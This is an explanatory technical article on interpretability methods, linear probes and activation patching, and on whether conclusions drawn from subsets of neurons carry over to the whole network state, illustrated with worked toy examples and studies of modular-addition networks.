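# Do linear probes and activation patching assume that neuron subsets agree?

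## How probes and patches use part of a network's state

Linear probes and activation patching are methods from interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers to test whether those numbers carry a given piece of information. In activation patching, researchers overwrite some of the numbers while the network is running and look at how the output changes.

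Linear probes and activation patching can each use a network's entire state at a given point. Researchers often use only part of it, such as fifty neurons out of several thousand or a single direction, but they usually want to learn about the whole network.

### The state and its parts

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a list of numbers called the activation vector, or state for short. Each number in the list is a coordinate.

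The vector that runs through the whole stack is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between token positions. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Each adds its output to the existing vector, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the input token's vector and everything the layers have added so far.

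The MLP contains a second, longer activation vector. It computes MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ maps h to a longer vector, the function σ acts on each entry separately (ReLU, a common choice, turns negative entries into zero), and W₂ maps the result back to the length of the residual stream. The entries just after σ are the MLP neurons. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the residual stream has 768 coordinates and each MLP has 3,072 neurons, according to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026).

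Because σ acts on each neuron separately, what an MLP computes depends on the choice of axes. Barez and colleagues argue that this is not true of the residual stream, because one could rotate its axes, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. Many authors still call residual coordinates "neurons", and in trained networks a few of these coordinates do stand out from the rest.

A subset is a choice of coordinates, such as the first and the third, or a random half. A subspace is the span of one or more directions, and a direction may mix all the coordinates. A subset is the special case in which the directions are coordinate axes. Suppose a network's state is (2, 5, 1) on one input and (4, 1, 3) on another. Copying the first coordinate from the second vector into the first gives (4, 5, 1). The direction (1, 1, 0) instead tracks the sum of the first two coordinates, which is 7 on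 the first input and 5 on the second. Patching the first vector along this direction subtracts 1 from each of those coordinates, giving (1, 4, 1). The sum now matches the second input's, but neither input had a 1 in the first place or a 4 in the second.

Researchers look at directions because a concept often doesn't correspond to a single coordinate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) begins with the old observation that the word vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "king" plus a fixed vector for the change of gender. That fixed vector is a direction, and all of its entries can be non-zero. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes features of this kind as spread across overlapping sets of neurons.

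### Linear probes

A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector and g turns the result into a prediction (a softmax for classes, the identity for regression). The researcher fits the weights W and bias b on labelled examples. For a yes-or-no property, W is a single row with one weight per coordinate, so the probe computes a weighted sum of the state and compares it with a threshold. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and scores the probe on held-out examples. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea as a way to see what each layer contributes, and reported that classes became easier to separate with a linear classifier in deeper layers.

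High accuracy means that the state contains the information and that a weighted sum is enough to extract it. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the state may encode the information in a different form from the one the probe tests for. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer.

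High accuracy can also mislead. A probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. It may also have enough capacity to fit almost any labelling. To check for this, Barez and colleagues recommend a test that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019, which involves training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how much worse it does.

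In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables through a fixed random transformation and then through a small untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. They then did the reverse and predicted the network's activity from the two variables. At a width of 1,024, the variables explained about 20% of the activity in the untrained network and over 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights. A linear probe can therefore recover a variable almost perfectly even when that variable explains only a small share of the network's activity.

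A probe's main limitation is that it can decode information that later layers never use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this by splitting activations into many separate features and removing some of them. (Removing part of a state, or replacing it with an average, is called ablation.) Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's answers but not the model's behaviour. Removing features that both relied on flipped the model's output much more often.

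### Activation patching

To find out what a network uses, one has to interfere with it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a question about landmarks. In outline:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect. The base input is "The Colosseum is in", and the source input is "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the network on the source input and save its activations.
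3. Run the network on the base input, but at a chosen layer and position overwrite the state, or part of it, with the saved values.
4. Let the run continue from there and compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the base input.

If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied values carried information about the landmark that later layers use. The two inputs share the same language, the same grammar and the fact that a place name comes next, so the patch cannot detect parts of the network that deal only with those things. A different pair of inputs would pick out different parts.

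The usual measure of the effect is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Subtracting cancels whatever raises both scores equally, such as a component that makes city names more likely. Logits also suit transformers because the residual stream is a sum, and each addition to it shifts the logits by a roughly fixed amount. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

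The measure can give credit to a patch that carries nothing over from the source. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the base input and +3 on the source input. A patch that brings the base run to +2 has covered five sixths of the distance. But a patch that breaks the computation, so that every token gets the same score, brings the difference to 0, which counts as half the distance. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately.

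Researchers run patching experiments in two directions, using a "clean" input on which the network shows the behaviour of interest and an altered, "corrupted" input on which it does not. Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the clean values were necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two components, noising either one removes it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either component is enough, denoising one restores the answer, but noising one has no effect because the other still supplies what is needed. Two groups of neurons with the same content could therefore each look dispensable in a noising experiment, even if the network would fail when both were noised together.

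Patching and probing can identify different places in the same network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, then copied states from a source image into an image with a different number of shapes. In the middle layers, copying the state of a shape present in both images moved the predicted count towards the source image's count, although a probe could read the count only weakly from shape positions in those layers. In the final layers, probes read the count from shape positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions no longer changed the prediction. The study covers one model and very simple images, with patching on 20 pairs, but it is enough to show that the two methods measure different things.

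### Using part of the state

A researcher can copy the entire state at a chosen position or only part of it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, lists the smaller units that people use, including single neurons, sets of neurons, and subspaces that do not align with the neuron axes.

A linear probe gives every neuron a weight, so one way to choose a subset is to rank the neurons by weight and keep the top ones. Barez and colleagues credit Dalvi and colleagues with using probe weights this way in 2019 to find neurons for a concept. A second probe, trained only on the chosen neurons, then measures how much information about the concept they carry by themselves, but not how much the discarded neurons carry.

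Interventions on selected neurons work like any other patch but copy fewer values. The smallest intervention in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) takes the activations for one input and sets a single neuron to its value on another. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* instead keeps only the highest-ranked inputs to a target neuron and replaces all the others with their average values. If the target's value barely changes, the small set was enough to determine it on those data.

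One can also patch a direction. For a direction v of length 1, the patched state is h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v, which changes only the state's component along v. The direction can be a probe's row of weights or can be found by training, as in distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for a subspace whose patching has the effect that a hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes subspace patching as a generalisation of patching whole components, and *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats patching single neurons as subspace patching along the neuron axes.

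Truncated embeddings come from search software more than from interpretability. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text or image, so that a program can find similar items by comparing vectors. To save storage, engineers sometimes keep the first few hundred coordinates and discard the rest. The search still works if the remaining coordinates preserve most of the similarities.

### Comparing the geometry of states

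That last condition concerns the distances between states, and one can write these down as a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table with the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. Suppose a network holds (1, 1, 1) for a picture of a cat, (4, 5, 1) for a dog and (1, 1, 13) for a truck. The cat and the dog differ by 3 and 4 in the first two coordinates, so their distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The other distances follow in the same way:

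| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Dog | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Truck | 12 | 13 | 0 |

An RDM contains no coordinates, so one can compare the RDMs of two networks, or of two parts of one network, even when their vectors have different lengths. A common method is to check whether the pairs have the same order, from closest to farthest, in both RDMs.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) puts a similar comparison into one score. Linear CKA first subtracts from each coordinate its average over all inputs. It then builds a table of dot products between the vectors for every pair of inputs, giving table K for one set of vectors and table L for the other. The score is the sum of all products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, divided by √(ΣKᵢⱼ² · ΣLᵢⱼ²), and runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the vectors doesn't change their dot products or the score, which is useful for comparing networks that may have learned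 the same thing along different axes. But a rotation can change what each half of the coordinates contains, so two whole states can have a CKA of exactly 1 even when their first halves hold quite different content.

If the researcher drops the third coordinate from the example, the cat and the dog are still 5 apart, but the distance between the cat and the truck falls from 12 to 0, and the CKA between the shortened vectors and the full ones is only about 0.40. A probe on the first two coordinates could never tell cats from trucks, and swapping those coordinates between the cat and the truck would change nothing. If the researcher dropped the second coordinate instead, all three pictures would stay apart and in the same order of distance. These effects are easy to see with three coordinates, but with 768 or 3,072 the researcher has to ask under what conditions a result on part of a state holds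 for the whole.

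## Four things that agreement between subsets can mean

A result from one subset of neurons is more likely to hold for the whole state if other subsets would have given the same result. Whether two results count as the same depends on the method. Two subsets can support equally accurate probes but arrange the inputs differently, or they can arrange the inputs alike but have different effects when patched.

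### The definitions

Take two subsets of a state's coordinates, A and B. For an input x, write h_A(x) for the values in A and h_B(x) for the values in B. Let y be some property of the input, such as its language. There are four things one can compare:

| Agreement in | What one computes for each subset | The subsets agree when |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The held-out accuracy of the best probe for y | The two accuracies are about equal |
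| Readout | The answer that this probe gives on each input | The two answers match on nearly every input |
| Geometry | The RDM | The distances come in nearly the same order |
| Causal effect | The change in the output when one patches the subset from a source input | The two changes are about equal for nearly every pair of base and source |

Agreement in information concerns only how much information each subset carries. One example is diffused redundancy, the finding that a probe on a random subset of a layer often performs nearly as well as a probe on the whole layer. Mutual information, I(h_A; y), measures the amount of information in a way that doesn't depend on the type of probe. It is the number of bits by which knowing h_A reduces the uncertainty about y. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

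Agreement in readout is stricter because it requires two probes to give the same answer on every input, and equally accurate probes can make different mistakes. Suppose two probes for a yes-or-no property are each right on 90 of 100 inputs. They agree on all 100 if they fail on the same ten, but on only 80 if their failures don't overlap.

Geometric agreement is the correlation between the ranks of the distances in the two RDMs, and doesn't involve y. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose A holds the length of a web page in words, and B holds the length and a second coordinate, which is +0.1 for French pages and −0.1 for English ones. Lengths run into the thousands, so the second coordinate barely changes any distance, and the two RDMs are almost identical. But if length and language are unrelated, a probe on A can only guess the language, while a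 probe on B can always identify it.

Causal effect depends on what the later layers do with the values. In the web-page example, if the later layers add the two lengths together and ignore the language coordinate, patching A has the same effect as patching B, although only B contains the language. Conversely, if A and B hold identical copies of a value and later layers use only the copy in A, the subsets agree in information, readout and geometry, but patching B has no effect.

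### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Probes on two subsets can also be equally accurate when the subsets hold different information. Suppose y is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and is written as two binary digits. If A holds only the first digit and B only the second, a probe on either subset predicts y correctly half the time, even though the two digits are independent.

Partial information decomposition is a framework for cases like this. It divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts, none of them negative. Redundant information (Red) is available from either source alone. Unique information (Uniq) is available from one source and not from the other. Synergistic information (Syn) is available only from both together. *A Perspective on Unique Information* (2018) sets out how the parts add up:

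I(A; y) = Red + Uniq_A

I(B; y) = Red + Uniq_B

I(A, B; y) = Red + Uniq_A + Uniq_B + Syn

In simple cases these equations determine every term. If A and B are both copies of a random bit y, all three quantities on the left equal 1, so Red = 1 and the other terms are 0. If A and B are independent random bits and y records whether they differ, neither bit alone gives any information about y, but the two together determine it, so Syn = 1 and the other terms are 0.

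In general, however, there are three equations for four unknowns. In the example with two binary digits, the left-hand sides are 1, 1 and 2, and every value of Red between 0 and 1 fits as long as Syn has the same value. Setting Red to 0, as most people would want here, requires a further definition. Once Red is fixed, the other three parts follow by subtraction. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) reports that researchers generally agree on the four parts for two sources and have made numerous proposals for the properties that a measure of redundancy should have.

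*A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) points out that mutual information mixes the parts, and so does conditional mutual information, which measures what A adds for someone who already knows B. By the equations above, conditional mutual information is Uniq_A + Syn. The same ambiguity affects a common experiment, in which a researcher removes a group of neurons and measures how far a probe's accuracy falls. The accuracy may fall because the group held the information itself, or because the remaining neurons' information was usable only in combination with the group's.

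### Noise that cancels

Synergy doesn't require anything as contrived as checking whether two bits differ. It can arise in a plain weighted sum. Let s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let n be random noise from a standard normal distribution, and suppose that two neurons hold

x₁ = s + 5n

x₂ = 5n

The best guess of s from x₁ alone is the sign of x₁, which is right unless the noise flips it. The probability of being right is Φ(1/5) ≈ 0.58, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second neuron holds only noise, so a guess from x₂ is right 50% of the time. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a linear probe with weights 1 and −1 is always right. x₁ alone provides about 0.03 bits of information about s, x₂ alone provides 0, and the two together provide 1. Since x₂ alone has no information about s, the redundant part is 0, and about 0.97 bits are synergistic.

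Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same construction to warn against treating a linear model's weights as measures of importance, because the two weights are equal in size even though x₂ contains none of the signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the weights for any mixture of signal and noise. If x₂ held 0.5n instead of 5n, the right weights would be 1 and −10, and ranking neurons by probe weight would put x₂ first. Ranking neurons by how well each one predicts s on its own would instead discard x₂, and accuracy would drop from 100% to 58%.

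The two neurons also show that agreement in geometry can be a poor guide to the other kinds of agreement. Noise accounts for nearly all the variation in both, so the distances between inputs come in almost the same order in x₁ as in x₂. If the network's output is x₁ − x₂, patching x₁ alone from a source with signal s′ and noise n′ changes the output to s′ + 5(n′ − n). The noise no longer cancels and has a standard deviation of about 7, whereas the unpatched network outputs only +1 or −1. The sign of the patched output matches the source's signal about 56% of the time. Patching x₂ instead gives s − 5(n′ − n), so the same noise shifts the output in the opposite direction.

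### One number on two circles

In the noise example, neither neuron is much use alone. Subsets can also disagree when each contains all the information. The following example is constructed, not taken from a trained network.

A network stores a whole number a from 0 to 6 and counts modulo 7, which means that it starts again at 0 after 6, like a clock with seven hours. One pair of neurons holds the position of a on a circle, at the angle 2πa/7. A second pair holds its position on another circle, at the angle 4πa/7:

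First group: cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)

Second group: cos(4πa/7), sin(4πa/7)

On the first circle, consecutive numbers are one seventh of a turn apart. On the second, they are two sevenths of a turn apart, so the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. No two numbers share a position on either circle, so each group alone determines the value of a.

A linear probe can also extract a from either group. For each possible answer c, the probe gives the first group's neurons the weights cos(2πc/7) and sin(2πc/7). The weighted sum is cos(2π(a − c)/7), which is largest when c = a. Doubling the angles gives a probe for the second group. Both probes are right on all seven numbers, so the groups agree in information and in readout.

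Their geometry is another matter. The distance between two numbers depends only on how far apart they are, counting round the clock by the shorter way:

| Steps between the numbers | Distance on the first circle | Distance on the second circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.87 |

The nearest neighbours of 0 are 1 and 6 on the first circle, but 3 and 4 on the second. There are 21 pairs of numbers, seven for each row of the table, so the rank correlation between the two RDMs is the correlation between the orders (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1), which is −0.5. The full four-neuron state has a third order, with numbers three steps apart closer than numbers two steps apart. Its rank correlation with each group is 0.5.

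The difference affects probes for other properties. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a is within one step of 0, meaning it is 6, 0 or 1. These three numbers are adjacent on the first circle, so a straight line can separate them from the rest. On the second circle, 3 and 4 lie between them, and the best straight line classifies only five of the seven numbers correctly. Two subsets can therefore agree about which number the network stores, while linear probes on them give different answers about a simple fact that follows from it.

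Subsets of a trained model's neurons can also agree in information without agreeing much in geometry. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, compared random halves of the coordinates in 170 vision models from 36 families by averaging the rank correlation between the halves' RDMs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the DINOv2 family had the lowest average, 0.37. Yet when Raju trained linear probes on 100 random halves of each model, DINOv2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points across halves, the fourth smallest of the 36 families. Similar accuracies don't show whether the halves misclassify the same photographs, and Raju did not test patching.

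### Patching one circle

To turn the two circles into a network with an output, let its score for each answer c be the sum of the two probes' scores:

score(c) = cos(2π(a − c)/7) + cos(4π(a − c)/7)

The highest score is always 2, at c = a. Take 0 as the base and 2 as the source, and copy only the first group's values from the source run into the base run. The network now computes its first cosine with a = 2 and its second with a = 0. The scores are as follows, with the highest in each column in bold:

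| Answer c | Base run (a = 0) | Source run (a = 2) | First group patched | Second group patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2.00** | −1.12 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −1.12 | **2.00** | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 3 | −0.28 | 0.40 | **1.25** | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −1.12 | 0.40 | −1.80 |
| 5 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −1.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.40 | −0.28 | −1.12 | **1.25** |

After the patch to the first group, the top answer is 3, which neither run gives. The first group now gives its highest score to 2 and fairly high scores to 1 and 3, the neighbours of 2 on its circle. The second group still gives its highest score to 0 and fairly high scores to 3 and 4, the neighbours of 0 on its own circle. Only 3 scores well in both groups. Patching the second group instead makes the top answer 6, so the two groups disagree in causal effect although each encodes the number in full.

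A researcher who measured only the logit difference would miss this. The difference, the score for 2 minus the score for 0, is −3.12 in the base run and +3.12 in the source run. Patching the first group raises it to −0.68, which is 39% of the way to the source value, and patching the second raises it to +0.68, which is 61%. Both results look like ordinary partial progress from 0 towards 2.

Patching the first group produces a third answer only when the source is two steps from the base, which is true of one third of all pairs of different numbers. The base's answer still ranks highest when the source is one step away, and the source's answer ranks highest when it is three steps away.

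### Networks trained on modular addition

The score formula is a small version of one that researchers have found in trained networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers, x and y, modulo 113. The logit for each answer c was close to a weighted sum of cos(2πk(x + y − c)/113) terms, one for each of five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each frequency corresponds to a circle on which consecutive numbers are k/113 of a turn apart. The five terms explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

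Most neurons belonged to only one circle each. For 433 of the 512, a function of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. The group for frequency 14 had 44 neurons, and their outgoing weights affected the logits almost entirely through that frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the network's error significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not.

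Later studies found the same grouping in other small networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11 available frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for a more general kind of modular addition, with nearly equal numbers of neurons at each frequency. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports frequency groups in a network of 18 neurons and mentions work that found similar features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic.

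How evenly neurons divide among frequencies depends on the training. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026), 512 neurons formed clusters of about ten for each of 48 frequencies when the training included a special penalty. With strong weight decay, a more common way to keep weights small, the neurons concentrated in a few low frequencies. The grouping also seems to depend on training neurons together, since *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a neuron trained alone on the task need not settle on a single frequency.

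The two-circle network differs from these trained ones in several ways, some of which affect the patching result. One is that it uses only two of the three frequencies available modulo 7. With the third circle added, at the angle 6πa/7, patching the first group leaves 0 as the top answer, with a score of 1.78 against 1.02 for 3. When all three circles have equal strength, patching any single one never produces a third answer. The network of He and colleagues covers every frequency, so it may be closer to this safer case. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses five out of 56. We can't tell from their deletions what a patch would do there, because deleting a frequency only removes one group's contribution, while a patch replaces it with the contribution from a different number.

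A single group is also less self-sufficient in practice than in the toy example. In principle, one frequency can be enough. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network whose neurons have suitably related weights and random starting angles gives the right sum with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The only condition on the frequencies is that none is zero, so the proof covers a network in which all the neurons share one frequency. But on a circle of 113 points, the cosine for the right answer is only about 0.0015 higher than the next highest, so a little noise can reverse their order. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because their cosines all peak at the right answer and mostly differ elsewhere.

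Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured how many frequencies a trained network needs. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31, for which there are 15 frequencies. They filtered the input weights to keep only the strongest frequencies. With two frequencies the network was right on 23% of held-out sums, with four on 57%, and with eight on 97%. The network's own later layers produced these answers and were trained on the full set, so a new probe trained on two frequencies might do better. But the results show that, for this network's own computation, the groups were not interchangeable copies of the answer.

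Trained networks also receive two numbers instead of one, and a group's activity depends on more than their sum. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) treated each frequency group in the first MLP layer as one object and plotted its position for every pair of inputs modulo 59. In three of four architectures, the positions filled a disc because the group in effect adds the two inputs' positions on a circle. Two pairs with the same sum can therefore land at different distances from the centre. The fourth architecture, which keeps the two inputs separate, produced a torus, a ring-shaped surface.

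In the analysis by He and colleagues, which replaces ReLU with squaring to make the mathematics tractable, the strength of a neuron's signal includes the factor cos²(πk(x − y)/p), where k is the neuron's frequency, x and y are the inputs, and p is the modulus. For numbers modulo 7, this factor is 0.05 at frequency 1 and 0.81 at frequency 2 when the inputs differ by 3. When they differ by 2, it is 0.39 at frequency 1 and 0.05 at frequency 2. So if probes on the separate groups make mistakes, they are likely to make them on different sums, even if they are equally accurate overall.

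The same analysis shows that, in a trained network, neurons within a group also cancel each other's noise. Each neuron contributes the useful term cos(2πk(x + y − c)/p) plus two unwanted terms that depend on the neuron's phase, the starting angle of its wave. The phases are spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted terms cancel across the group. A few neurons from the group would carry the signal but keep much of that noise. Some error remains even after full cancellation, because the network also gives extra score to the answers 2x and 2y, about half as much as to the right one.

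Whether subsets agree therefore depends heavily on how a researcher draws them. Each subset in the two-circle example is an entire frequency group, chosen because of what it does. A random half of the layer that He and colleagues trained would contain neurons of every frequency, about 23 of each if the groups are equal in size. Two such halves would probably have similar geometry, even though the frequency groups do not. With only ten neurons per frequency, as in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, a random half would have about five of each, and the two halves could differ considerably in how well their noise cancels.

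## Which conclusions need the assumption and which do not

Anyone who says that probes and patching assume agreement between subsets is accusing researchers of reasoning like this:

1. The analysis reads or changes only the coordinates in subset A.
2. Some property P turns out to hold of A.
3. Whatever holds of A holds of the whole state.
4. So P holds of the whole state.

The argument is valid, and its third line is the one that would need subsets to agree. That line is false as a general rule. In the two-circle network, for example, 0 is closest to 3 and 4 in one group of neurons but to 1 and 6 in the whole state. However, a researcher needs the line to be true only for the property they have measured, and for some properties it is true of every network.

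### Probes

The argument doesn't apply to a probe on the whole state, because its first line is false for such a probe. The probe gives a weight to every coordinate, so its accuracy depends on all of them together. That accuracy can be perfect even when the subsets disagree badly, as it was for the two noise-cancelling neurons.

A probe on a subset does fit. Suppose it succeeds. If the researcher gives every coordinate outside A a weight of zero, the result is a full-state probe with the same answer on every input. Write acc(S) for the accuracy of the best possible linear probe on a set of coordinates S. Then

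acc(A) ≤ acc(S) whenever S contains A

Mathematically, adding coordinates never lowers accuracy. It never lowers mutual information either, because the equation for I(A, B; y) contains both terms of I(A; y) and adds two that can't be negative. The same is true of a probe on a single direction, since the component of a state along v is a weighted sum of all the coordinates. So success on part of the state carries over to the whole, whether or not other parts would have given the same result.

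The inequality concerns the best possible probe, but a probe trained on limited data can get worse when it has more coordinates to work with. Suppose y is +1 or −1, one coordinate holds 2y plus standard normal noise, and another 767 hold only noise. A probe on the first coordinate alone is right Φ(2) ≈ 98% of the time. A simple full-state probe uses the difference between the average states of the two classes as its weights. Each noise coordinate gets a small weight by chance, and with n training examples the accuracy is about Φ(4/√(4 + 768/n)), which is 88% for 100 examples and 98% for 10,000. Even when the trained probe scores lower, the whole state holds at least as much information as the first coordinate, because a full-state probe that gives the noise coordinates zero weight still scores 98%. If a researcher tries many subsets and keeps the best, part of the winning score is luck, and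 the researcher should measure it again on fresh examples.

We learn much less when a probe fails on a subset A. In the noise-cancelling example, a probe on x₂ does no better than chance, although the two neurons together determine the signal. To conclude that the whole state lacks y, the researcher has to assume that A holds as much usable information about y as the whole state does. Agreement between A and the remaining coordinates isn't enough. Suppose one neuron holds s/2 + 5n and another holds s/2 − 5n. A probe on either one predicts s correctly about 54% of the time, so they agree in how much information they hold about s, but their sum is exactly s.

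The remedy is to train a probe on the whole state, which is usually possible in artificial networks but not in brains. In the mouse recordings that Raju also analyses, a brain area needed only ten simultaneously recorded neurons to qualify. Even when a probe fails on the whole state, a different kind of probe may succeed. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a simple nonlinear probe beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on a standard measure of classification. The task was about agreement between tokens, and the result held across several sizes of the Pythia language model.

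Monotonicity doesn't extend to geometry, because adding a coordinate can reorder the distances, as the third coordinate did for the cat, the dog and the truck. A researcher who treats the RDM of a sample of neurons as the RDM of the whole layer therefore assumes that neuron subsets agree.

Other conclusions need subsets to disagree. For example, to show that a model stores a fact in fifty particular neurons, a researcher needs a probe to succeed on those fifty and fail on all the other neurons. If every random half of a layer supports an accurate probe, no half is the location of the fact. Probe weights don't reliably show the location either. If ten neurons hold identical copies of a value, a probe trained with the usual penalty on squared weights gives each of them a tenth of the total weight. With a penalty on absolute weights, every way of dividing the total among the ten gives the same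 penalty. A ranking by weight could then put all ten below a neuron that carries less information.

Even if neuron subsets agreed, a state could still contain information that the network does not use. W₂ maps an MLP's neuron activations to a vector with fewer entries, so some directions among the neurons have no effect on the output. In the smallest GPT-2, these directions span at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* examines the part of the activations that lies in those dimensions and finds that much of their geometry survives. Dot products between pairs of activation differences, taken before the activation function, predicted the corresponding dot products in the unused dimensions with r² ≈ 0.8 in every layer but the first. The activations also stayed approximately linearly separable. A probe can therefore succeed by reading a part of the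 state that W₂ discards.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a probe may predict whether a model will refuse a request only because earlier layers encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. This limit applies equally whether the probe uses every neuron or only fifty.

### Patching

Whole-state patching doesn't need subsets to agree either. It copies every coordinate at one layer and position, so it measures the effect of that state regardless of how the network divides the content among the coordinates. But the next layer also receives information from other positions through attention. Anyone drawing a conclusion about the whole layer would therefore have to ask whether it assumes that subsets of positions agree.

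When a researcher patches only a subset, the comparison with probes breaks down. The researcher chooses a probe's weights and can set any of them to zero. After a patch, the network's own later layers read the state, and they read the unpatched coordinates along with the patched ones. An effect from A therefore implies nothing about the effect of the whole. Two tiny networks, each with a state of two coordinates, show how it can go wrong in either direction. The table gives their outputs after each patch:

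| Coordinates patched | h₁ − h₂, base (1, 1), source (3, 3) | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), base (0, 0), source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First | 2 | 0 |
| Second | −2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

In the network that subtracts, patching either coordinate changes the output, but patching both leaves it at 0. In the ReLU network, patching either coordinate leaves the output unchanged, but patching both fully reproduces the source's output. The ReLU network's two coordinates therefore agree in causal effect, yet their shared result is wrong for the whole state. Measuring the effect of the whole state requires patching all of it at once, which usually takes one more run per pair of inputs.

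Many patching studies claim only that subset A is sufficient for a behaviour, which they test by denoising, or necessary for it, which they test by noising. A claim of sufficiency doesn't depend on whether other subsets agree with A, since they may be sufficient too. But for A to be necessary, the other subsets must differ from it, because A wouldn't be needed if one of them held a usable copy of the same information.

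If A and its complement (all the other coordinates) together make up everything that later layers receive, then "A is necessary" and "the complement is not sufficient" describe the same result. For this to hold in a transformer, the complement has to include the states at other positions. Noising A in the clean run gives corrupted values in A and clean values everywhere else. Denoising the complement in the corrupted run gives the same values, and therefore the same output.

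To conclude that the network keeps the relevant content only in A, a researcher needs to show that denoising A restores the behaviour and denoising the complement doesn't. Showing that A is necessary isn't enough. In the ReLU network, with (1, 1) as the clean state and (0, 0) as the corrupted one, noising either coordinate removes the output, so both are necessary, but neither is the location of the content. Joshi and colleagues give a similar warning about circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. If ablating a circuit changes the behaviour, this establishes the ablation's effect on the prompts tested, but not that only the circuit is responsible.

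### The conditions for each claim

In the table below, "the rest" means all the coordinates outside A.

| Claim | What it needs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state contains y in linear form, because a full-state probe succeeds | Nothing about subsets | Score the probe on held-out examples |
| The whole state contains y in linear form, because a probe on A succeeds | Nothing about other subsets | Score the probe on examples that played no part in choosing A |
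| The whole state lacks y in linear form, because a probe on A fails | A holds as much usable information as the whole | Train a full-state probe |
| Any subset of this size would support an equally good probe | Agreement in information | Train probes on many random subsets |
| The whole state arranges inputs as A does | Agreement in geometry between A and the whole | Compare the two RDMs |
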